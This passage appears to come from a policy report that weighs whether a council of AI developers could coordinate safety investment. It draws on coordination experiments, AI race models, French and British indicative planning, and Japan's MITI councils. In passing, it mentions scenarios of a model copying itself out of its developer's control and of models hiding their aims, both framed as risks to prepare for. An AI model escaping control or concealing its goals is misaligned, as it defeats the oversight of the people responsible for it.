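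The most visible difference is that one player sent a message in Barcelona and both did in Manchester. That cannot be the whole explanation, because two-way messages worked better in the 1992 experiment. Ellingsen and Östling's *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* cites a later stag hunt experiment in which one-way messages again worked better, by 52 per cent to 34. It concludes that talk consistently improves coordination in these games, but by widely varying amounts, so the 90 per cent figure is not a reliable forecast for AI companies.

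Charness also found that timing matters. In sessions where the sender had to choose before writing the message, and the receiver knew this, the messages made no statistically detectable difference. A developer that announces its safety spending after its board has approved the budget is in much the same position, so a council would do better to meet before its members settle next year's spending.

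Promises have less effect in the prisoner's dilemma, but they can still help. In Charness's version, senders promised to cooperate 80 per cent of the time, but 90 per cent of all choices were to defect. Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, ran a version at the University of Pittsburgh in which cheating a cooperative partner gained a player 10 points instead of 30. Cooperation rose from 22 per cent without messages to 40 per cent with them. It rose by the same amount when players heard no promises and saw only what their opponent had done in the previous round against somebody else. In the stag hunt, by contrast, promises worked somewhat better than a record of past behaviour. If developers are free-riding, publishing what each one spent last year might help as much as discussing what they will spend next year.

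Most of these experiments involved two players. Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, studied groups of nine, which is closer to the number of frontier developers. Each person chose an effort level from 1 to 7. In the harder of their two games, everyone's pay depended on the lowest choice in the group. If all nine chose 7, each earned $1.30, but anyone who chose 7 when another person chose 1 earned only $0.10. AI safety may resemble this game, since one company's disaster could harm all the others. Messages helped the groups reach the best outcome, but every member sent one and saw how many people had sent each message. A council without the Chinese developers, or without one reluctant American company, would not meet those conditions.

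Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled 45 estimates from games in which self-interest conflicts with the good of the group. Communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation (1.01), a large effect in this kind of research. *Reward, punishment, and cooperation*, a meta-analysis of incentives, put the effect of punishments at 0.70. Face-to-face discussion had a much larger effect (1.21) than written messages (0.46). Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in *Institutions and Cooperation*, analysed a much larger collection of experiments, with almost 230,000 participants. Of the nine game features they compared, communication and sanctions increased cooperation most.

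### Why talk works on people, and whether it works on firms

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a purely selfish player should ignore every promise. Real people do not, and the reason matters for a council.

Ellingsen and Östling show that a slight preference for honesty can explain much of what happens in stag hunts. Suppose some people tell the truth when they have nothing to gain by lying. Listeners who expect this believe a promise and act on it. A more strategic speaker, who foresees their reaction, does best by promising the risky choice and then making it. A few honest people, or even just the belief that they exist, can therefore lead the others to make the risky choice. The argument does not extend to the prisoner's dilemma, where the strategic speaker would make the promise and then break it.

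Hoenow and Pourviseh (2024), in *Intragroup communication in social dilemmas*, ran a field experiment in small communities in which group members could talk before deciding how much to contribute to a common pot. Talking raised contributions, probably because people felt they ought to keep their word. The researchers ruled out two other explanations, that talking helped people understand the game better and that it led them to expect more from one another.

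This finding is a problem for the case for a council, which depends on a shared vision changing what companies expect of each other. If talk works mainly through conscience, the large effects in the laboratory are little evidence that it changes expectations. Those effects also depend on the same person making and keeping the promise. A company's delegate to a council may feel bound by what was said there, but the finance chief who cuts the safety budget eight months later was not in the room. OpenAI, for example, interpreted its 20 per cent pledge more broadly after the two leaders of its Superalignment team had left. The stakes are also much higher for companies than for the players in Manchester, who took home about £8.

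Companies have some reasons to keep promises that players in the experiments lacked. The experimenters in Manchester and Barcelona kept players anonymous and changed their partners every round to stop reputations from forming. AI developers know each other well, and their staff move between them, so a company that breaks a promise can lose researchers as well as goodwill. A sense of obligation to keep one's word probably matters less when a firm makes the promise than when a person does, while reputation matters more. That would make talk more useful against mutual doubt than against free-riding, as the theory also predicts.

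### Races, and plans for when prevention fails

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the standard model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1, and care slows it down. The team with the highest capability minus care wins, and the probability that its system is safe equals its level of care.

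In the two-team version, a race can push care very low. Suppose both teams know that one leads by Δ. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a safe win by the rival is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. If the leader chooses care s, which is also the chance of avoiding disaster, the team behind has an expected payoff of s(1 − e) from letting it win. To overtake, the team behind must cut its own care to just below s − Δ, which is also roughly its expected payoff from doing so. It therefore stays behind only if s is no higher than Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader stays ahead only if its care is at most 0.2, which means at least an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to one-half, that limit doubles to 0.4.

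A council might reduce enmity between developers, for instance through agreements to share the benefits of a breakthrough. But Armstrong and his colleagues also found that danger increases as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can judge how far to cut back on safety. So while sharing figures on safety spending can build confidence, sharing how close each company is to its next advance could make the race worse. The two kinds of information are hard to separate, since the share of computing power spent on safety also indicates how much is left for everything else.

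The model has only one race, with one winner. Today's developers sell successive AI systems to customers who might leave after a serious failure, so they probably have more room to be careful than the model implies. The model would describe the industry better if companies came to believe that a single release would decide the race.

Mengesha's paper is about a neglected part of safety work, the capacity to respond once prevention has failed. Companies state in their safety policies what will make them halt or restrict a model, but they say little about what other companies, cloud providers and governments should do next. Mengesha attributes this to free-riding, because society as a whole benefits from preparedness while whoever slows down or keeps staff on standby bears the costs. Companies also prefer to stay vague because publishing a plan would weaken their position in negotiations with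 regulators and competitors.

Uncertainty about the risk makes underspending worse. Mengesha cites climate experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg in which groups had to invest enough to avoid a catastrophe. When players did not know where the danger point lay, investment collapsed, even among people who preferred to cooperate. Nobody knows the danger point for AI either. A council could help its members agree on a working estimate, though that estimate could still be wrong.

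The proposed remedy is a registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control. Each developer, cloud provider and agency would file a dated plan stating what would trigger action, what the organization would do and what resources it had set aside. The registry would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. A minimal version would need only scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises.

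A registry of plans is a good way to reduce doubt, since each company would learn what the others intend to do. It would do less to prevent the free-riding that Mengesha blames, because a company could file an excellent plan and leave its standby team unfunded. Mengesha therefore suggests tying the quality of plans to government contracts or access to public computing power, and having companies post bonds that they would forfeit if they failed to act. These are penalties, so a registry that used them would no longer rely on talk. Mengesha argues that even a voluntary registry should be judged against the present lack of coordination, in which companies would first explain their plans to one another during a crisis.

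## How a published long-term vision can steer investment: France, Britain and AI research agendas

The third premise in the case for a council is that a shared vision changes what companies expect of one another. Laboratory games offer little evidence on this, but governments have tried setting such a vision for whole economies. From 1946 France used multi-year plans to guide private investment, and its system became the model for indicative planning elsewhere. Britain borrowed much of the method in the 1960s but gave up its National Plan within a year.

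### How a forecast can make itself come true

Pierre Massé, who ran the French planning commission from 1959, gave the usual explanation of how such a plan works, which Caldari (2024) sets out in *Uncertainty and Planning*. A company deciding whether to build a steel mill needs to know the price of steel years from now, and today's prices are a poor guide. The company has to guess, as do its customers and suppliers, and their guesses may conflict. For example, carmakers might plan to double their output while steelmakers plan no increase.

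Planning tries to remove the clash in five steps:

1. Firms tell the planners what they expect to produce, buy and invest.
2. The planners add up these forecasts and look for gaps, such as too little steel for the cars.
3. Representatives of each industry adjust their forecasts until they fit together.
4. The government publishes the result.
5. Each firm invests in the expectation that the others will do what the plan describes, and together they make the forecast come true.

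Massé called the plan an "uncertainty reducer". He also hoped that people who had helped to agree on it would feel bound to carry it out (Cardim de Carvalho, 2019, *Economic Planning under Capitalism*). Much the same sense of obligation makes promises work in experiments.

The British economist James Meade worked out the theory more formally in *The Theory of Indicative Planning* (1970). He compared a plan to a complete set of forward markets, in which people agree today on the price of goods for delivery years later. If a carmaker could buy its 1970 steel in 1965, the price would reveal any shortage in time for someone to build a mill. Few such markets exist, so a plan substitutes for them. *Indicative planning* (Nielsen, 2008) describes the information in a plan as a public good that markets cannot spread efficiently, which is the economic argument for having a government collect it.

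A growth forecast can fulfil itself only if firms that believe it expand at the rate it predicts. Suppose every firm expands by 2 per cent a year plus half the growth it expects in the whole economy. Firms that expect 2 per cent growth will expand by 3 per cent. If the plan forecasts 4 per cent and they believe it, they will expand by 4 per cent and the forecast will come true. If it forecasts 6 per cent, they will expand by only 5 per cent and trust the planners less next time. A forecast is more promising when firms face an assurance problem, because high spending can sustain itself once every firm expects it.

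When carmakers expand, steelmakers gain customers, so one firm's investment makes another's more profitable. But one AI developer's spending on interpretability brings its rivals no customers, and at most makes them less afraid of falling behind if they spend more themselves. The French mechanism applies more directly to the developers' suppliers. Testing firms, security contractors and universities that train safety researchers all need years to expand, and they would be more willing to take that risk if they knew how much work developers expected to give them.

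### Misreporting, shocks and collusion

The first step depends on firms answering honestly. Brunner (1967), a former Treasury economist, pointed out in *The Plan that failed* that a firm's forecasts might well reach its competitors, so a firm that expected to lose market share would be unlikely to admit it. If three companies each have a third of a market and each forecasts a 40 per cent share, their forecasts add up to 120 per cent of the market. Brunner also complained that nobody asked firms how sure they were, so the planners' totals mixed definite intentions with "the pious hope".

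AI developers would have similar reasons to exaggerate their future safety spending, especially if regulators read the answers. Each would then expect its rivals to spend more than they intended, until the first year's figures came out. If developers instead reported budgets their boards had already approved, the answers would be more accurate but would come too late to influence other developers' budgets.

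A second objection is that pooling forecasts can reduce uncertainty about what other firms will do, but not about inventions, wars or foreign trade, which no firm controls. Nielsen notes that indicative planning leaves these out. Meade's theory addressed this by planning for each possible course of outside events. *The Planning of Future Action*, a chapter on the theory, calls these courses environmental paths and concedes that working out a programme for every one would be a serious problem for an individual firm. Ten events that each might or might not happen produce 1,024 paths. The objection is more damaging in AI than it was in steel because the main uncertainty in AI is the technology itself.

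Planning can also turn into collusion. Brunner warned that matching rivals' investment to expected demand could become legalised market sharing, and Kindleberger (1967), in *French Planning*, observed that collusion removes more uncertainty than information does. A council that discussed only safety budgets would risk this less than one that discussed release dates.

### The French commission and the money behind it

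The French government set up its General Planning Commissariat in January 1946 under Jean Monnet, who had been negotiating for American aid in Washington. The Americans wanted a systematic account of what France needed, and the Commissariat published its first document in English as well as French, with Congress in mind. The First Plan began in 1947 and focused on coal, electricity, steel, cement, agricultural machinery and transport. The government later extended it to 1952 to match the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe.

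The commission was small, with no more than 35 professionals on a staff of 140. Its modernisation commissions, which brought together employers, workers and civil servants, did most of the work. Some dealt with one industry, such as steel, and others with a subject that affected all industries, such as manpower. About 3,000 people served on these commissions and their working parties for the Fourth Plan, which covered 1962 to 1965.

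By then the procedure was well established. The government chose a growth rate for the economy from several options and added its main objectives. The commissions turned these into targets for each industry, and the staff sent the figures back and forth until they were consistent. This took at least three years. Within each industry, firms settled who would build what. Massé wanted the commissions to reach agreement without voting, hoping that everyone who agreed would keep to the plan.

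So far this looks much like a deliberation council, but the early plans also had a great deal of money behind them. The state had nationalised coal, electricity and the railways, and firms in the other priority industries knew they might be next. The private capital market worked badly, so a company that wanted to expand had to use its own profits or ask the government. Steelmakers got public capital on condition that they merged. According to Kindleberger, public funds and bank credit paid for 61 per cent of the steel industry's investment under the First Plan. Caldari adds that the First Plan's targets for its six priority sectors were imperative, and only the rest were indicative.

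These levers did not always work, even within the state. Some nationalised companies were more protective of their independence than private ones. When the commission wanted a cheaper tunnel through the Alps at Fréjus, the government overruled it and chose Mont Blanc.

### What the French plans changed

The planners' forecasts were often too high or too low. Kindleberger reports that the First Plan underestimated demand for electricity, which should have been among the easiest things to predict. Industries reached some of the Second Plan's four-year targets in two years. The Third Plan aimed for growth of 5 per cent a year from 1958, but a financial crisis and the austerity that followed cut it to about 1 per cent for a time. The same plan allowed six years to restore the balance of payments, but after a devaluation this took nine months.

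An inaccurate forecast can still be useful if the alternatives are worse. In a published comment on Kindleberger's paper, Stanislaw Wellisz described a study by Armand Van Nimmen that compared the Fourth Plan's implied forecast for 1963 with forecasts from three simpler methods, such as scaling up the whole economy in proportion. The plan's forecast was substantially closer to what happened.

Van Nimmen then asked why some industries kept closer to the plan than others, ranking 16 sectors by how well they fulfilled it and by how much they relied on government funds for investment. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The correlation between fulfilling the plan and relying on a firm's own profits was −0.59. A check against forecasts in other European countries did not support the alternative explanation that some sectors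 were simply easier to predict. Sixteen sectors is a small sample, and Wellisz did not regard the result as proof. Still, it is the most direct evidence on whether firms followed the French plan because they believed it or because the state was paying, and it favours the second explanation.

It is harder to establish whether the plans raised investment overall. France grew quickly after the war, but so did West Germany, whose government rejected planning. Estrin and Holmes (1983), in *French planning and industrial policy*, judged that planning made a highly significant contribution to industrial policy and performance until the mid-1960s and a smaller one after that. Replying to later work by the same two economists, Murrell (1990), in *Result-Oriented and Process-Oriented Evaluations of Indicative Planning*, argued that the information needed to judge planning by its results will always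 be incomplete, so researchers also need to examine how the planning was done. He had already done this in *Planning and Coordination of Economic Policy in Market Economies*, where he tested the planning procedures of France, Japan, the Netherlands and Sweden against five criteria and concluded that planning had been far from successful in coordinating government policy. He was not assessing the coordination of private firms, but firms can hardly rely on a plan that ministries ignore.

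Kindleberger thought the plans' strongest effect might have come from the meetings. Businessmen who had learned caution in the stagnant 1930s heard one another predict expansion and came to believe in it, and he compared the atmosphere to a revivalist prayer meeting. If he was right, publishing a vision would achieve little without the hundreds of working sessions that preceded it. It would also matter whether a developer sent its finance chief, who might need persuading, or its head of safety, who would not.

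The system weakened as circumstances changed. Public funds and bank credit fell from 61 per cent of steel investment under the First Plan to 11 per cent under the Third, as companies financed more of their own growth. The Common Market, the forerunner of the European Union, exposed French firms to foreign competitors who had no seat on the commissions. Agreement also became harder. In 1946 it was obvious that France needed power stations, but by the 1960s the planners had to choose between private and public consumption, and Cardim de Carvalho argues that consensus on such questions was unlikely. Estrin and Holmes also point to politics, because the planners had lost their place in the French elite. These changes overlapped, so nobody can say how long the plans would have kept their influence if the credit alone had continued.

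A council on AI safety would face from the start some of the problems that France met later. Chinese developers would probably be outside it, just as foreign firms were outside the French commissions, and American developers raise most of their money without the government's help. Members might agree quickly on protecting model weights, which is perhaps the closest equivalent to building a power station. It would be much harder for them to agree on how far to slow the development of new models.

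### Britain's National Plan

Britain had the meetings and the published targets but little of the money. In 1962 a Conservative government created the National Economic Development Council, in which ministers, employers and trade unions discussed how to raise growth. The council adopted a target of 4 per cent a year. Labour won power in October 1964 and set up a Department of Economic Affairs under George Brown, who published the National Plan in September 1965. The Treasury kept control of taxes and public spending, so the new department had few means of carrying out its plan.

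The plan's central target was a 25 per cent rise in national output between 1964 and 1970, or about 3.8 per cent a year. Brunner suspected that this figure was chosen for political reasons. The 4 per cent target had been discredited after a payments crisis and 3.5 per cent was uninspiring, but a rate in between gave an attractive round number over six years. Brunner was writing for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a think tank hostile to planning, but he had published the first version of his critique in 1965, before the plan's outcome was known.

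In early 1965 almost every sizeable British firm received a long questionnaire asking what it would produce, invest and employ up to 1970. Firms were told to assume that the economy would grow by 25 per cent and that exports would have to rise up to twice as fast as before, so their answers could hardly test whether 25 per cent was realistic. They learned nothing about future tariffs, the exchange rate or whether Britain would join the Common Market. Even government purchasing departments were reluctant to tell their suppliers what they planned to buy.

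The day before the Cabinet discussed the draft, Sir Burke Trend, the government's most senior official, questioned the target of increasing exports by 5.25 per cent a year. He asked, "Will this be credible and convincing?", according to The Independent's *Utopian idealism gives way to economic reality*.

By 1966 the plan was in trouble, and ministers had to decide whether to admit it. In March one of them promised to review the estimates with industry during the year, according to Hansard (1966), the record of Parliament. On 28 June Brown told MPs that the plan was still the basis of the government's strategy (Hansard, 1966). A week later he wrote privately to the prime minister, Harold Wilson, that the targets now seemed less likely to be met on time, in a letter published by the National Archives as *Failure of National Plan* (Brown, 1966). But he did not want to change the 25 per cent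 figure, because that would "raise problems of confidence in industry". He suggested rolling the plan forward to cover 1967 to 1972 instead.

He never got the chance, because on 20 July the government responded to a run on the pound with spending cuts, higher taxes and a freeze on wages and prices. A firm that had built a factory expecting 25 per cent growth now faced a government deliberately holding growth down. This ended the National Plan, though the National Economic Development Council survived until 1992.

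British firms lacked a reason to believe that the government would stick to the plan when doing so became expensive. In 1965 they could see that ministers might have to choose between growth and the value of the pound, and could guess which ministers would choose. France had faced the same choice in the mid-1950s and kept expanding until its foreign reserves were almost gone. French governments also abandoned targets, in 1958 and 1963, but by then firms had seen a decade of expansion, much of it financed by state credit. The British plan had no such record when its first crisis came.

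The equivalent for AI would be a government that endorsed a vision of careful development and then pressed companies to release models faster to stay ahead of China. After Anthropic's dispute with the military, American developers would probably discount any vision that depended on the current administration's patience.

### Two shared visions for AI safety

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest thing to a common plan for safety research. It came out of an April 2025 conference in Singapore with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including China and the United States. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI attended. A committee of scientists drafted the document, and the participants commented on the draft.

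The document divides the field into three kinds of work: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them once they are in use. It also identifies research, such as ways to measure risk, that rivals could share because all of them would benefit. Its contributors took part as individuals and did not commit their employers or governments to anything. The document gives no funding amounts or deadlines and does not assign the work to anyone.

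The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, has more official standing. Governments commissioned the series after the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition under Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and several international organisations. The United States, which had backed the first edition, declined to back this one. The writers had the final say over the content. The report summarises the evidence on what AI can do, what risks it brings and how well safeguards work, and it deliberately makes no policy recommendations. It therefore does not name a level of spending, a date for reaching it or anyone who should pay.

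Neither document was meant to be a plan, so it would be unfair to call them failures. But both leave out firms' own investment plans, the part of indicative planning that is supposed to change behaviour. French firms told the commissions what they intended to build. A developer can learn from the Singapore Consensus which problems researchers consider important, but not how many people a rival will assign to them next year.

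A council could add that part without starting over. Each developer might report how much staff and computing power it expected to devote to each of the Singapore Consensus's three kinds of work, and the council could publish the totals beside the list of problems. Readers could then see gaps in the planned work, as the French planners could see the shortage of steel.

### Planning when capabilities change within months

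French planners needed at least three years to prepare a plan that then ran for about four. AI progresses much faster. METR, which tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR estimated in November 2026 that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours.

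At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year and a thousandfold in the three years it took to prepare a French plan. Errors in the rate also compound. In March 2025, when the best models managed about an hour, METR estimated that the horizon was doubling every seven months. A council that had relied on that estimate would have expected a horizon of about seven hours by November 2026, roughly a quarter of what models achieved on METR's newer and harder tasks. Over four years, the horizon would grow a little over 100-fold if it doubled every seven months, but about 10,000-fold if it doubled every 3.6 months.

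Nobody can write a detailed four-year programme on that basis, but some parts of a vision would stay relevant longer than others. The need to detect whether a model is hiding its aims will probably outlast several generations of models, while a list of specific tests may be out of date by the time a council approves it.

One way to cope is rolling revision, in which a council updates its vision at fixed intervals and always looks the same distance ahead. The *International AI Safety Report* already does something similar, and added two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025 because a yearly report could not keep up. Brown's letter shows the danger of revising a document that is also meant to steer investment, since firms may take any change to a target as a sign that the planners have lost faith in it. Announcing the timetable in advance would help, because firms would read less into a scheduled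 revision than into one made in a crisis. But a company may still hesitate to start a three-year project if the council could drop it from the list in six months.

The alternative is a conditional target, in which members commit to a specific action if a certain event happens. This is Meade's answer to outside events, limited to the one or two paths that matter. The LessWrong proposal for a 25 per cent safety share is an example. If progress speeds up, the same commitment takes effect sooner, so the council does not have to admit a mistake. Companies that disagree about how fast AI will advance can still sign, since those that expect slow progress also expect to pay later.

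The trigger for a conditional target has to be set well below the point of danger, because preparation takes time. Suppose a council wants safety teams in place when models reach a time horizon of 200 hours, and a company needs nine months to hire and equip them. At the current rate, the horizon doubles two and a half times in nine months, which multiplies it by about 5.7. The company would therefore have to start hiring when models reached about 35 hours. On METR's trend, that would happen only about six weeks after its November estimate.

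The measurement also has to keep working as models improve, and METR finds that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Developers usually know what their unreleased models can do before anyone else does. A company about to cross a costly threshold would have a reason to delay the test, so an outsider would have to do the scoring here too.

Rolling revision suits the list of research problems, which should change as people learn more. For spending, conditional targets are a better fit, because a company deciding whether to match its rivals needs a promise that will still hold after the next model comes out.

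## Japan's deliberation councils with and without state controls

Japan offers a clearer test than France of what councils can do without state controls. Its trade ministry lost its strongest controls over industry in the 1960s but kept its councils, which still meet. If discussion alone could steer investment, the councils should have kept steering it after the ministry lost those controls.

### Who picks the members and who writes the report

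A 1948 law lets Japanese ministries set up councils to bring in private expertise, reflect public opinion and make administration fairer. *Councils, policy analysis and policy evaluation* (2022) counts 118 formal councils in July 2012, plus an unknown number of informal ones. The Industrial Structure Council advises the trade ministry, which was called the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) until 2001 and has been METI since.

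Ministry officials do most of a council's work. They run its secretariat, and through it they strongly influence the council's membership, agenda and reports, according to SGI's *Consensus-Building*, part of a German foundation's 2024 assessment of governments. Officials have occasionally removed scholars who disagreed with them.

Council members also joined the process late. RIETI's *Dynamics of Japan's Trade and Industrial Policy in the Post Rapid Growth Era* (2020), a history commissioned by the ministry, describes how officials prepared each year's new policies. They drafted ideas in March and April, narrowed them down in internal hearings and settled the main points by mid-July. They put the programme to the Industrial Structure Council and the governing party's commerce committee only in late July or early August. The budget request went to the Finance Ministry by the end of August,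 so council members had just a few weeks to discuss the programme.

### The visions for the 1970s and 1980s

The council also published a long-term "vision" of Japanese industry about once a decade. Its vision for the 1970s appeared in May 1971, but an internal ministry group had set out much the same framework nine months earlier.

A 1963 vision had favoured heavy industry and chemicals. Its criteria were fast productivity growth and a high income elasticity of demand, which means that sales grow faster than people's incomes. In 1971 the council added two criteria: whether an industry would worsen pollution and overcrowding, and whether it offered safe and satisfying work. It concluded that Japan should move towards "knowledge-intensive" industries such as computers, aircraft, industrial robots and software.

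The council named industries but gave individual firms no quotas. More detailed plans for each industry followed, including one that urged machinery manufacturers to develop their own computer and aircraft technology and adopt common standards. Public lending also shifted toward favoured industries. According to RIETI, electronics firms received a quarter of the ¥65 billion that public lenders provided under a special law for machinery and electronics from 1971 to 1977, and 86 per cent of the ¥95 billion provided under its successor from 1978 to 1984. So even after the ministry had lost its strongest controls, a firm in a favoured industry could borrow on good terms.

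By the time of the next vision, in March 1980, Japan had caught up with the West in most technologies. The council now wanted firms to create new technologies in fields such as biotechnology, new materials and advanced computers. It expected them to do most of this voluntarily. The government would help shrinking industries adjust, but only temporarily.

Japanese industry shifted from smelting and basic chemicals towards machinery and electronics, but this is weak evidence that the visions worked. The price of oil rose from $2.60 a barrel in January 1973 to $11 a year later, which gave every firm a reason to leave energy-intensive industries. As Noble points out in *Japan's New Industrial Policy* (2025), the planners behind the early visions could also see Japan's future by looking at America and Europe, because Japan was still catching up. An AI council would lack this advantage, since frontier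 developers have nobody ahead of them to copy.

### The controls behind the early councils

In the 1950s, a firm's representative on a council dealt with officials who could decide how much coal or cotton the firm was allowed to import. The table lists the main controls.

| Control | How the ministry used it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign currency | Set how much firms could import | Ended in the 1960s |
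| Technology licences | Approved or blocked contracts with foreign companies | Largely relaxed from 1968 |
| Development bank loans | Steered long-term credit to chosen industries | Continued, but mattered less as firms found other finance |
| Tax relief | Let firms write off approved equipment early | Lost value as corporate tax rates fell from the late 1990s |
| Administrative guidance | Asked firms to act, without a legal order | Continued, with fewer penalties behind it |

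The strongest of these controls was over foreign currency. From 1949 the government collected all the foreign currency the country earned and rationed it. In the 1950s, 70 to 80 per cent of the currency budget went to goods for which the ministry allocated currency to individual firms (Okazaki 2017, *Development state evolving*). The ministry could give more to firms that exported more or bought modern equipment. It could also limit an industry's output by limiting its imported raw materials.

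The Japan Development Bank, a public lender founded in 1951, made more new long-term loans in the 1950s than all the private banks together. From 1952, a firm in a designated industry could also write off half the value of new equipment in the first year. This cut the firm's tax bill that year but raised it later, so the relief was worth less than the tax it postponed. Interest rates were around 10 per cent, so postponing ¥100 of tax for five years saved the firm about ¥38.

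Control over foreign companies also gave the ministry bargaining power abroad. In 1960 IBM wanted official permission to take its Japanese profits home. In the resulting deal, IBM licensed its basic computer patents to Japanese manufacturers and put off making computers in Japan for two years (Shimamoto, 2021, *Unintended consequences of industrial policy*).

Administrative guidance had no legal force, but firms had to consider what else the same officials could do to them. It was also a way around competition law. *Fair Trade Commission vs. MITI* lists it among the ways cartels became widely tolerated in Japan after the American occupation ended in 1952.

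### The failed bill and the steel dispute

Japan began to liberalize its trade in the early 1960s as it prepared to join the OECD, a group of rich economies, and abolished the currency budget in 1964. RIETI calls currency allocation the biggest control the ministry lost.

The ministry had tried to replace it with a 1963 bill under which officials, firms and banks would have agreed on mergers and investment in industries such as cars, special steels and petrochemicals. Firms that followed the plans would have received loans, tax relief and protection from competition law. Banks and much of industry opposed the bill, and it lapsed in 1964 without a vote. Business leaders had sat on the ministry's councils for years and were happy to continue, but they did not want to give those discussions legal backing. The officials evidently doubted that discussion would be enough. They later set up voluntary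 joint bodies in a few industries, including petrochemicals.

A dispute in the steel industry soon tested what the ministry could do without new powers. During a slump in 1965, it told steelmakers to cut production. A joint cut would raise prices for every firm, but each would do best by free-riding on the others' cuts. Sumitomo Metal refused. In the usual account, the ministry threatened to cut Sumitomo's coking coal imports, and the company gave in. Miwa and Ramseyer (2002), in *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats?*, argue that Sumitomo won and that later scholars mistook the ministry's face-saving press releases for fact.

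In both accounts, discussion alone did not persuade Sumitomo. The usual account is that the company yielded to a threat to its supply of raw materials, while in Miwa and Ramseyer's account even the threat was not enough.

### Did the ministry's guidance produce growth?

Chalmers Johnson made the best-known case for the ministry in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982). He described Japan as a "developmental state", in which an elite group of officials chose the industries the country needed and built them up with credit, protection and guidance, while leaving the firms private and competing with one another. The book is a detailed history of what officials tried to do between 1925 and 1975, but it has no comparable case without the ministry, so it cannot establish how much of the growth would have happened anyway.

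*Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan* (1996), by Richard Beason and David Weinstein, compared how fast 13 broad industries grew from 1955 to 1990 with how much help they received through cheap development bank loans, subsidies, tariff protection and tax relief. On the whole, help went disproportionately to slow-growing industries, the opposite of what would be expected if officials had successfully chosen industries that would grow fastest. Beason and Weinstein also found no evidence that the help raised productivity.

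The negative sign does not mean that support slowed an industry down, since coal mining, for example, received support because it was in decline and miners had votes. The industries in the study were also so broad that a successful programme for computers could be hidden in the figures for electrical machinery. Beason and Weinstein measured money and protection, so their results have little bearing on whether the councils helped firms to coordinate, but they do make it harder to credit the ministry with Japan's overall growth.

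Miwa and Ramseyer go further and deny that the government ever seriously tried to steer the economy. They argue that Japanese voters kept electing a pro-business party, that its politicians rarely gave officials the means to overrule firms, and that the courts strictly limited officials' discretion. Their argument is hard to reconcile with the currency rationing of the 1950s, though it fits the years after 1964 better. They also assume that few firms will follow unprofitable instructions unless forced. That seems reasonable, but it does not rule out a useful council where firms face an assurance problem, because each firm's most profitable choice then depends on what it expects the others to do.

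In *The East Asian Miracle* (1993), the World Bank doubted that favouring particular industries had achieved much in the region, but it praised the councils of Japan and several of its neighbours. When a government sets rules with all the affected firms present, it cannot easily bend them later for a favoured firm. Firms then have less reason to lobby in private and more reason to invest, because they expect the rules to last. The Bank relied mainly on descriptions of fast-growing economies and did not compare otherwise similar industries with and without councils. It also focused mostly on trust between business and government, whereas an AI safety council would need developers to trust one another as well.

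Okazaki argues that industrial policy helped Japan's rise, but only because firms and other bodies kept correcting the ministry when it tried to intervene too much.

### Aircraft, petrochemicals and computers

Shimamoto's comparison of three industries supports that view. In each, the ministry first considered a single state-backed company, and the results depended heavily on what firms did next.

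Aircraft makers went along with the plan. In 1959 the government and private investors founded a company to design, build and sell the YS-11 airliner. Six manufacturers worked for it as subcontractors, charging their costs plus a profit, so none of them had much reason to cut costs or find out what airlines wanted. By fiscal 1969 the company had accumulated losses of ¥8.6 billion, and it lost another ¥14.5 billion the following year. The manufacturers argued that the government should cover the losses because they had only followed instructions.

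The ministry left petrochemicals to private firms but wanted only a few large ones. It set a minimum capacity for new plants making ethylene, the raw material for many plastics, and raised it from 100,000 tons a year in 1965 to 300,000 in 1967. Officials and established producers expected this to deter newcomers, but the newcomers found ways to build large plants, and the established firms built more of their own.

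The Petrochemical Cooperation Roundtable Conference, one of the voluntary bodies that followed the failed bill, made the problem worse by issuing demand forecasts that turned out to be far too optimistic. Firms planned plants to meet the forecast demand, and the ministry had no grounds for rejecting them because it relied on the same figures. When demand fell in the 1970s, the industry had far too much capacity. This is one of the clearer cases of shared forecasts affecting what firms built, although part of the forecasts' influence came through the ministry's power to approve plants.

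Computer manufacturers rejected the single company outright. The Finance Ministry was also reluctant to pay, so in 1961 the trade ministry settled for a more limited plan in which seven manufacturers jointly owned a company that bought their computers and rented them to customers. This solved a cash problem, since the Japanese firms, unlike IBM, could not afford to wait years for rent. But when a customer returned a machine, its manufacturer had to buy it back at its remaining book value, so firms still bore the cost of making poor computers. The state also subsidised joint research, while the firms continued to compete in production.

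Foreign machines made up 79 per cent of the value of computers delivered in Japan in 1961. From 1968 domestic machines outsold them. Shimamoto concludes that policy worked best when it reduced particular risks and left firms free to compete. But the computer industry succeeded with protection and subsidies as well as discussion. The ministry obstructed imports of a popular IBM machine, and public bodies favoured domestic models. In August 1963 the national universities had 20 Japanese computers and one foreign one. Between 1972 and 1976 the manufacturers, by then in three groups, received about ¥57 billion per group to develop machines that could compete with IBM's. The ministry later paid half the cost of their joint chip research.

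### Do councils only ratify what officials have decided?

Japanese critics have long complained that council members follow a script that officials wrote. The ministry's yearly timetable and the origin of the 1971 vision both support this complaint.

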